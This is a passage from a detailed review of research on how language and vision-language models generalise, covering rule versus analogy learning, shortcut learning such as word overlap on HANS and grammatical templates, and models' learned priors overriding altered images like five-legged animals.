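The low score for GPT-4 is hard to interpret because the human participants hardly agreed with one another on adjectives ending in -ive and -ous. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 for -ive and 0.05 for -ous, compared with 0.90 for -ish. For -ous adjectives, thirteen participants leaned towards -ity and nine towards -ness. Another group might well have produced a different majority for many of the words. The participants also all had degrees, while much of the Pile is informal writing from the web.

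Hofmann and colleagues found a related difference when they compared GPT-J's probabilities with people's familiarity ratings for 19,320 real words. People find a rare word more familiar if they recognise its parts, as in "precancellation", but GPT-J gave such words slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. Word frequency accounted for 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but 37% in people's ratings. These differences are less surprising given that GPT-J was trained to estimate how probable words are, not to judge how familiar they seem.

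### Rules from weights, examples from context

GPT-J learned about -ity and -ness in training, so this knowledge was in its weights. Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of learning generalise in the same way (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, 2022).

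The test works with any items that have two features. In an invented version, a learner sees that a blue circle is a "dax", a blue square is a "dax" and a red square is a "fep". It then has to name a red circle, which it has never seen. Colour alone explains all three examples, so a learner that uses the simplest sufficient condition will say "fep". A learner that compares whole items should give each answer about half the time, because the red circle shares its shape with a "dax" and its colour with a "fep".

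| Item | Colour | Shape | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | blue | circle | dax |
| AW | blue | square | dax |
| BW | red | square | fep |
| BX (new) | red | circle | fep by rule, a tie by similarity |

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items, where each feature was a string of 32 numbers, so neither feature had an advantage at the start. They showed BW twice as often as the other items to make both labels equally common, though the results were the same without this. They also included items with a third label to distinguish a tie between two labels from random guessing.

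In one experiment, each kind of item kept the same label throughout training and the context contained nothing useful, so the network had to store the labels in its weights. When it received the new combination, it always followed the rule. In another experiment, the labels changed with every sequence, so the network could find them only in the context. Either rules or similarity would solve the training problems, so training favoured neither. When this network received the new combination, it split its answers evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner should.

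Chan and colleagues then gave the test to a language model with 70 billion parameters, using words for colours and shapes and nonsense words as labels. They tested only learning from context, because testing learning in the weights would have required retraining the model on controlled data. The model already favoured colour, so they measured a baseline preference in a condition where neither feature was more informative. The model relied on colour more than at baseline when colour predicted the label, and on shape more when shape did, so its learning from context was partly rule-based. The effect was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

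Chan and colleagues suggest that the large language model differed from the small transformers because language contains many patterns in which only a few features matter, and a large enough model learns to look for such patterns in its context. They supported part of this explanation by training a small transformer on sequences that could be solved only by rule, after which it also used rules for new sequences. Making the small transformers bigger did not have this effect. The evidence for the role of size therefore comes only from a comparison of three language models, and nobody varied the text those models learned from.

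### Two meanings of "rule"

These experiments and the suffix study use "rule" differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Chan and colleagues found that transformers generalise by rule from their weights, while Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-J generalises from its weights by analogy. For Chan and colleagues, a model is rule-based if it relies on one sparse feature, meaning the smallest part of the input that is enough to predict the label. For Hofmann and colleagues, a rule is a symbolic statement with a condition and a change, such as "if the adjective ends in -ish, add -ness". A learner that has such a rule doesn't need to store the resulting words.

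GPT-J chose -ness for -ish adjectives in 598 of 600 trials, whatever came before the ending, which would count as almost perfectly rule-based in the first sense. Hofmann and colleagues still reject a rule in the second sense, because GPT-J's confidence depended on how often each noun appeared in its training data.

The tasks also differ. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly. No such feature exists for -ive adjectives, so to do better than always choosing the more common ending, a learner has to consider more of the word. A network might rely on one feature where that is enough and on overall similarity where it isn't. An exemplar-based model could even pass the test with the red circle if it ignored shape when measuring similarity.

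### Learning from context compared with fine-tuning

Besides relying on one feature, a learner can go beyond its examples by drawing conclusions that follow from them but don't appear in them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well a model does this with information in its prompt and with the same information learned through fine-tuning. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

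One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. In training, these celebrities' names came before their descriptions, such as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model was given a description and had to choose the name. With all the training examples in the prompt, it was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, scoring well below chance. It consistently chose other names, which had come *after* a description in its training examples. It had apparently learned from fine-tuning which names could follow a description, and chose from those regardless of what the description was.

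Lampinen and colleagues also used invented words, so earlier training could not help. In one test, the model had to work out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Learning from context again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The margin was larger for syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning still produced some correct conclusions here. The researchers suggest that simple word associations may be enough for some syllogisms, because a model may link "troff" to "yomp" if both often appear with "glon".

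A more realistic test used descriptions of 110 categories of animals and objects, with every meaningful word replaced by an invented one. Fine-tuned models now did better than chance on reversed statements. Other facts in the set may have helped, because a model that learns "birds include eagles" and also "eagles have wings" has another way to infer "eagles are a type of bird". Learning from context still did better overall. Neither method did well when the only fact about a category in training was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to work out the rest.

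The weakness of fine-tuning comes partly from what the training examples contain. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions while the original information was in its context, then added these to the fine-tuning examples. This improved performance in most of the tests, sometimes beyond that of learning from context. So the model could draw the conclusions, but fine-tuning on the bare facts often didn't make them available later.

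These results don't conflict with Chan and colleagues' finding that learning from weights was the more rule-based kind. A network can base its answers on a single feature and still be unable to use a fact in reverse. In the celebrity test, a narrow regularity about which names follow descriptions led the model to the wrong answer.

### Can language models induce logical rules?

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) asked models what rule they had found, which neither of the earlier experiments did. They used a task that psychologists had already given to people. The learner sees sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, has to work out which ones are "wudsy", and is told the right answers after each set. Of the 112 possible rules, 34 depend only on the object itself, such as "blue or small", and the other 78 involve other objects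 in the set, such as "the same colour as another object".

Some of the models did about as well as people. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly for the simpler rules, compared with 93.2% for people. For the rules involving other objects, GPT-4 scored 73.7% and people 79.2%. Gemma 7B, a much smaller model from Google, scored 78.4% on these, close to people. Both models are now several generations old, so we can't infer much from these scores about the limits of current ones.

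Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. For the simpler rules, its labels matched the stated rule 96.3% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the rule and the labels came from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule before the labels in the same answer, so it may have been following what it had just written. Its accuracy on the simpler rules also fell from 98.7% to 93.4% when it had to state a rule, so it may have been doing something else when it gave only labels.

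The rules GPT-4 stated often differed from the real ones. By the end of the task, it had found a rule equivalent to the correct one in 44% of the simpler cases, compared with 82% for a program that searches explicitly through combinations of logical operators. It found none of the 78 rules that involved other objects. It usually listed features of objects that had been "wudsy" so far. When the rule was "same colour as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles and small circles that weren't green, which accounted for 39% of the answers it had already been given.

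A list like this looks more like a collection of exemplars than a general rule. But people may do something similar, since the original study could not get useful descriptions of their rules from them. Loo and colleagues therefore compared the pattern of right and wrong answers during learning. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers. On new lists of objects, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than the program with built-in logic. A version fine-tuned on the *correct* answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%, so the close match did not come simply from learning the task well.

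The match held up when the researchers left 20 rules out of the fine-tuning, but most of those rules combined familiar parts in new ways. The fine-tuning made almost no difference on two rules of a new kind, in which an object was "wudsy" if its shape had the majority or the minority colour. The model applied what it had learned from people's answers to new combinations, but apparently not to new concepts.

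### What would count as evidence of a rule

The best evidence for rule induction comes from cases where a rule and overall similarity predict different answers, such as the red circle. If a model is following a rule, its answer should also stay the same when researchers change something irrelevant to the rule, such as the stem of an adjective or the frequency of similar words. Researchers can also test how far a rule extends. In Loo and colleagues' study, GPT-4 sometimes replaced "not a circle" with "a triangle or a rectangle". The two descriptions were equivalent because the study used only those three shapes, but a star would fit only "not a circle".

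A good test must also be one that a learner without rules would fail. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) shows how easily a test can fail to meet this requirement. It re-examines a study in which Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning tracked GPT-2, an early language model, during training. GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within each class. Jian and Manning took this as evidence that the model learned abstract classes first.

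Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same test to a learner that could only memorise. It estimated the probability of each word t after a verb v from that verb's examples alone:

P(t | v) = (number of times t followed v + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words seen after the verb, V is the size of the vocabulary, and a larger k makes each new example change the estimate less. The learner had no classes, and nothing it learned about one verb affected another. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in about 98% or more of simulations. With k at 1, the classes appeared first in 70%. The test for classes required only that verbs be closer to their own class than to the other, while the test for individual verbs required differences above a fixed size. A learner that changes slowly can meet the first condition long before the second. GPT-2 may still learn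 abstract classes first, but the order in which the differences appear does not establish that it does.

Supporters of rules and supporters of analogy can both claim some of the evidence. The first group can cite Chan and colleagues' transformers, which ignored an irrelevant feature completely, and GPT-4's success with simple logical conditions, while the second can cite GPT-4's lists of features and the effect of word frequency on GPT-J. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that the choice between rules and analogy may be ill-defined for neural networks. Part of what a network learns about "give" is what "give" has in common with "sell", and the same weights hold knowledge of the individual word and of what the words share.

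Behaviour can still show how widely people or models apply a pattern. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that people could extend an invented verb from active to passive sentences, or the reverse, even when they attached no meaning to it. The language models did so only when they could draw an analogy with the meaning of known words.

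O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, tested transfer directly by changing the rules of arithmetic, for example by reversing the digits of every number or making every result negative. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on eight such changes and tested it on a ninth. Its accuracy rose by 31 percentage points when the ninth change was to make results negative, but by less than one point for another change, and it fell by 25 points when two digits swapped places. The fine-tuning did not teach the model a general ability to work out new rules from examples.

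O'Brien and colleagues also tested finding a rule separately from applying one. Most of the models scored higher when the prompt stated the rule than when it gave hundreds of examples. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, got 51% of the problems right when it had to find the rule from 512 worked examples, and 82% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. GPT-5 did slightly better with 512 examples (87%) than with the stated rule (84%), and reached 96% with both. Ordinary arithmetic happened to give the correct answer about 20% of the time.

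## Sentence structure as a shortcut in text models

Several rules can fit the same training examples, and a model may learn one that its developers did not intend. If the longest option in every quiz question is correct, a model that picks the longest option will score as well as one that works out the answers from the questions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In text models, a shortcut can rely on sentence structure.

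### Why training favours shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars and moons apart. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location, or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the objects moved.

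An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and that part contains the same regularities as the rest. To expose a shortcut, they need test data in which the shortcut and the intended feature lead to different answers. A conflict test is similar, but it uses an instruction to oppose the learned pattern, while a shortcut test changes only the data.

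Training itself can't distinguish the two features either. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability p that the network gives to the correct label:

loss = −log p

With cross-entropy loss, each training step raises the correct label's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. A network guessing between two labels has a p of 0.5. Once it has used location to bring p up to 0.99, each picture changes the scores only a fiftieth as much, so further training teaches it little about shape. Geirhos and colleagues report that this loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

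That explains why a network keeps a shortcut, but not why it finds the shortcut first. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks learn whichever solution is easiest, and that this depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the training procedure. For example, a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, could not have used location in the star task. The usual training procedure also favours simple functions. The argument risks being circular, because "easiest" could just mean "whatever the network learned". Researchers can use it to make predictions only when they can tell in advance which feature is easier, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge is often not yet possible.

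### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted in advance how a shortcut would fail in natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first one. The second method would also accept "The judge paid the actor", which does not follow.

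They expected models to learn the second method from MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of the pairs, all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 2,158 of these, so the overlap rule was right 89% of the time and wrong in only 261 pairs. In about half of the exceptions, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could learn to check for negation and otherwise keep the rule.

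To test this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the words always overlap. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs. The table shows how BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did on some of the constructions after training on MNLI.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | BERT correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100 |
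| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0 |
| The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. | No | 39 |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | No | 6 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | No | 50 |

BERT got 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs right. On HANS, it averaged 98% where the second sentence follows from the first and 12% where it doesn't, when guessing would give 50%. Three older types of model did no better overall. People who took the test online got 76% right, with almost the same accuracy for both answers, so they found some sentences hard but were not relying on overlap. Three linguists averaged 97%.

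BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed to avoid this failure. McCoy and colleagues cite separate work in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They think BERT had this information but that MNLI gave little indication of how to use it for inference. The training data were not the only cause, however, since a model that received each sentence's grammatical structure as part of its input did better on some constructions than two others trained on the same pairs.

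Later models improved on HANS without solving it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports overall HANS scores for models of several sizes trained on MNLI. The basic BERT scored 62.4% and a larger BERT 73.8%. GPT-2 medium scored 61.2% and GPT-2 large 70.8%. T5-3B, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, scored 78.9%. These scores look better than they are, because a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. If T5-3B was right nearly every time the second sentence followed from the first, it was right only about 58% of the time when it didn't. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores don't show how a current chatbot would do.

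### Sentence templates and subject areas

A model could use the structure of a single sentence as a shortcut, as well as the overlap between two sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models link a prompt's grammatical form with a subject area and use that link to answer. In their opening example, a model correctly answered "Where is Paris located?" with "France". It gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical form but no meaning.

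Shaib and colleagues define a template as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A template t is a possible shortcut for a subject area d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

To control this link, they built a training set from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. The template for countries produced sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that no word such as "located" would reveal the topic. The final set had 21,606 examples covering 17 kinds of fact.

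They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available language model, on this set and tested them on several versions of each prompt: the original wording, one with synonyms, one with antonyms, one with random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different structure. Each version also came in a mismatched form, for example with a fact about a country in the template for genres. The table gives the percentage of correct completions, first with the matching template and then with a mismatched one.

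| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

With the original wording, a mismatched template lowered performance by 41 to 54 percentage points, and larger models were no less vulnerable. With matching templates, the models did as well on antonyms as on synonyms, although antonyms reverse the meaning. Shaib and colleagues conclude that grammatical form can override meaning.

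The results support a link between form and subject, but a weaker one than the Paris example suggests. The models' accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% with random words that kept the sequence of parts of speech intact, so the models must also have been relying on some of the original words. Substituting antonyms leaves many of these words in place. For example, "Where is Paris undefined?" differs from the original question by only one word.

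The vague wording also makes the mismatched tests hard to interpret. If a prompt refers only to "an established relationship", only its template indicates whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that relies on the template is using the only clue the training data provided. This is a learned pattern, but it's less clearly a shortcut than relying on word overlap, where the meaning of the sentences always determined the right answer.

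Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, an instruction collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of templates. For each test item, they sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly, and treated the successful ones as matching. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. On a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% with the successful templates and 48% with the others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, scored 33% with both.

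This sorting would produce a gap for any model that is sensitive to wording, whatever the reason, because a prompt that worked will usually still work after a small change, and one that failed will usually still fail. Shaib and colleagues suggest high accuracy with antonyms and random words in the matching templates as a more specific sign of reliance on grammatical form. OLMo-2 scored only 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which by their criteria looks more like a link between particular words and a task than reliance on grammatical form. OLMo-2 was also the only model known to have trained on these tasks, so they describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

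Shaib and colleagues also report that links between form and subject can make models less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

### Misleading examples in post-training

FlanV2 is used in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added misleading patterns to post-training data in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In some of the data, the good answers always contained an irrelevant date or common word, and the bad answers never did. In other data, the good answers came from an unusually narrow range. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the examples.

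They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the good one more probable relative to the bad one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also learns from good and bad answers, but they don't have to come in pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each entry gives the score with 10% misleading examples, then with 90%.

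| Task | Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Contain a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic | Results from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a text | Contain a common word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a text | Contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
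| Questions on a text | Come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a text | Always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Stated constraints | Only three different words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Stated constraints | Word limit and a fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Stated constraints | A banned word and a fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

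An extra word or date barely changed accuracy, perhaps because a model can add one and still give the right answer. Accuracy fell most when the pattern replaced the answer itself. When 90% of the good answers read "no answer", SFT models got only 10.8% of the questions right. Accuracy sometimes rose with more misleading examples, as with SFT on arithmetic with small results. In their example, Shuieh and colleagues kept the result small by adding a final division to an ordinary problem. The solution was still correct, so a model could learn valid arithmetic from it.

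They conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust for arithmetic, and that SFT is better for questions about a text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the SFT models went through their data three times instead of once, with weight updates scaled four to seven times larger. DPO and KTO may have preserved more of the original model simply because they changed it less. Every condition also included misleading examples, so the results can't show how much the first 10% lowered performance.

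The last three rows are the most relevant to instructions, because their prompts stated requirements for the answer. One prompt asked for coherent text with at most 12 words per sentence, each sentence ending in "upon". Shuieh and colleagues expected that a model might learn to add such an ending everywhere and ignore the constraints. But in two of the three tasks, nearly all the models failed even with 10% misleading examples. They may have been unable to satisfy the constraints at all, in which case their failures don't show that a learned pattern overrode the instructions. Only the task with the three-word vocabulary had scores high enough to fall noticeably, and they changed by less than six points. Even there, the scores don't show how many of the errors came from the learned vocabulary.

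None of the other experiments on sentence structure tested an explicit instruction against a learned pattern. Models tested on HANS received two sentences and no request, so nobody could tell them to ignore word overlap. Shaib and colleagues changed the wording of prompts but never told a model to disregard sentence form. Both sets of experiments show that a learned pattern can mislead a model when the data change, but they do not test whether an instruction would have helped.

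### Correcting a shortcut by retraining

An obvious way to correct a shortcut that the training data support is to add examples that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and retrained their models. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Two of the older models did worse on MNLI, with one falling from 72.4% to 66.0%.

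A good score after this kind of retraining could mean that the model had only memorised the new constructions. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some constructions out of the added data and tested BERT on those. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 100% on sentences that swap subject and object. It also correctly rejected the inference from "Unless the senators ran" to "The senators ran". But in 97% of cases it now rejected valid inferences such as the one from "Because the banker ran" to "The banker ran", which it had always accepted before. The retraining had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, in which nothing in an introductory clause counts as true.

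Adding examples also requires researchers to know what the shortcut is. Other methods keep the same data and change how much each example counts. One of them, GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group of examples has the highest error, but researchers still have to define the groups. In tests by Korakakis and colleagues, it raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 72.5% and lowered its MNLI score from 84.9% to 84.3%.

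Their own method, InterpoLL, finds the exceptions automatically. A much smaller model trains on the data first, and the examples it gets wrong count as exceptions, on the assumption that a small model relies heavily on shortcuts. During the main training, each typical example i is then blended with a random exception j that has the same label:

z = (1 − λ) f(x_i) + λ f(x_j)

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The network has to predict the shared label from the blend z, in which the shortcut is weaker. Training on these blends raised the HANS score to 75.6%, with an MNLI score of 84.6%, and took five hours instead of four. Another method, CNC, took 39 hours and did worse on both tests.

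Overall accuracy can fall more on other tasks. Korakakis and colleagues also trained models to detect abusive posts on Twitter. GroupDRO raised accuracy on posts that didn't fit the usual pattern from 35.6% to 57.3%, but lowered overall accuracy from 81.3% to 76.2%. InterpoLL reached 61.2% on those posts and 78.8% overall.

Even when a method improves the answers, the shortcut may remain in the network. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily a separate program could detect word overlap from BERT's internal representations, with higher scores meaning easier detection. The score was 2.9 with ordinary training and 2.7 with InterpoLL. It rose to 4.5 with Conf-reg, even though that method raised the HANS score to 71.9%. Most of these methods seem to change how a network uses the shortcut feature without removing it.

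Rebalancing can't help if the shortcut comes from the way training presents the data. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and a model must write out the one that reaches a given target. Only the first step is difficult. During training, the model receives the correct previous step each time it predicts the next one, so it can get every later step right by looking up a single connection. This shortcut uses up nearly all of the training signal. Models trained this way chose the correct path no more often than chance.

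Hiding some of the previous steps during training made the puzzle learnable, and so did training the model to predict several future steps at once. Both remedies became less reliable as the number and length of the paths grew. Frydenlund argues that they work mainly by giving the model smaller versions of the problem to learn from, and that blocking the shortcut is not essential.

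## Counting legs in altered pictures

A learned pattern can also conflict with what a picture shows. A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text. Its vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which a language model uses to write an answer. The language model has learned from text that dogs have four legs, so it could answer a question about a dog's legs without using the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested for this using pictures of familiar things with one wrong detail, such as a dog with five legs.

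### Making the pictures

For the leg task, Vo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept one picture per animal, in which the extra leg was clearly visible. That left 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five), each saved at three resolutions, for a total of 273 images. The checking was necessary because image generators also tend to reproduce familiar patterns. For example, Gemini often drew four rings when asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo.

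Five of the six other subjects involved familiar things. The sixth was a grid invented for the study, in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rose steadily towards the centre, except in one cell. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures of the familiar subjects. They averaged 17% correct on the main test, ranging from 14% for GPT-4.1 to 20% for o4-mini. The table gives the averages in per cent.

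| Subject | Change | Images | Correct | Usual answer | Usual answer as share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Car and shoe logos | An element changed, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 207 | 6 | 93 | 99 |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9 | 89 | 98 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26 | 68 | 92 |
| Game boards | A row or column added or removed | 84 | 2 | 93 | 96 |
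| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22 | 43 | 56 |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn to reverse the right answer | 396 | 51 | – | – |

The models answered yes-or-no questions about the illusions, such as whether two circles were the same size. They got 78% right for the ordinary illusions and 24% right for the redrawn ones.

### What the errors have in common

The last column of the table helps to separate a prior from poor eyesight. It comes from the two columns before it:

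share of errors = usual answers / (100 − correct answers)

For the animals, this is 94.14 / (100 − 2.12), or about 96%. A model that counted badly would sometimes answer "three" or "six" for a five-legged dog, but these models almost always answered "four".

However, a model that overlooked the extra leg would also answer "four". The chess pictures are more informative because the researchers took pieces away or replaced them. A model that overlooks things should count too few pieces, but 92% of the errors matched the usual number, which includes a piece that is no longer there.

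The grids are weaker evidence than they look. Vo and colleagues made up the patterns, so the models could not have learned them in training, and 56% of the models' errors still matched the surrounding cells. But the odd cell differed from the pattern by only one, so a model that was off by one in a random direction would match the pattern in half of its errors.

### Telling the models to rely on the picture

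None of these questions asked the models to set aside what they knew, so Vo and colleagues added an instruction not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to "answer only based on what is visible in the image". Average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 18.9%. Asking the models to double-check their answers instead raised it from 17.1% to 19.8%. On the leg task, telling them to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.1% to 2.8%.

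These scores are low for such direct instructions, but they don't measure exactly how well the models followed them. The instructions described how to reach an answer, so a model that relied entirely on the picture but missed the fifth leg would have followed them and still got the question wrong.

Small changes that strengthened the prior sometimes had a larger effect. When the questions named the subject, as in "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle", o4-mini's accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44% to 16%.

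On the leg task, the researchers also showed two models a normal animal and one with five legs, both correctly labelled, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. That may not mean it detected the extra legs, since 75% of the test animals had five legs and a model that always copied "five" from the example would have scored 75%.

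With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual count in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. The prior was therefore probably not its only obstacle.

### Can the models see the extra leg?

People can easily see the alterations. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. Even when the image appeared for only a fifth of a second, people got 50% right. Low resolution doesn't explain the models' failure either, since their average accuracy across all the subjects pictured was 15% on the smallest images and 18% on the largest.

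Some much smaller models can also find the extra leg. Moondream-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, can mark the position of each object it counts, and it got 74% of the altered animals right. Molmo-72B, a larger model, got 90% right when it used a similar ability. So the pictures contain enough information for a machine to count the legs, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini may process images differently and may not pick up that information.

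Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using only the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. It was right 95% of the time. A classifier that used the last layer of the language model was right 89% of the time. The complete model nearly always answered "four", so it did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides it.

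This is the most direct evidence for a prior, but it has two weaknesses. Gemini made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg. LLaVA-OneVision-S was also poor at counting. It was right only 66% of the time when telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer to bias it.

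Removing the background raised the five main models' accuracy across all subjects from 17% to 38% and reduced the usual answer from 76% of responses to 35%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background triggers the learned answer. But for the animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half of the body, which also makes the legs easier to find. Answers that were neither correct nor usual rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models often miscounted even when they did not give the usual answer.

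In another control, the researchers showed the models an original animal and its altered version side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 12% of the time. Either a strong prior or a failure to see the difference could explain this result.

Both causes probably contribute. The chess errors and the effect of naming the subject are hard to explain without a prior. But o4-mini's response to the hint suggests that it also had trouble seeing or counting the legs.

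### Misleading objects in ordinary pictures

Five-legged dogs are rare, so the leg test might reveal little about everyday use. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for similar errors in existing picture quizzes. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as ski poles that make a walking person look like a skier.

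To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question only if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models. This left 124 misleading patterns. Some of the errors, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, look more like failures of perception than of prior knowledge.

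Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions. The best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing, while the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same quizzes. The scores were low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong. On the generated pictures with misleading features, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51%.

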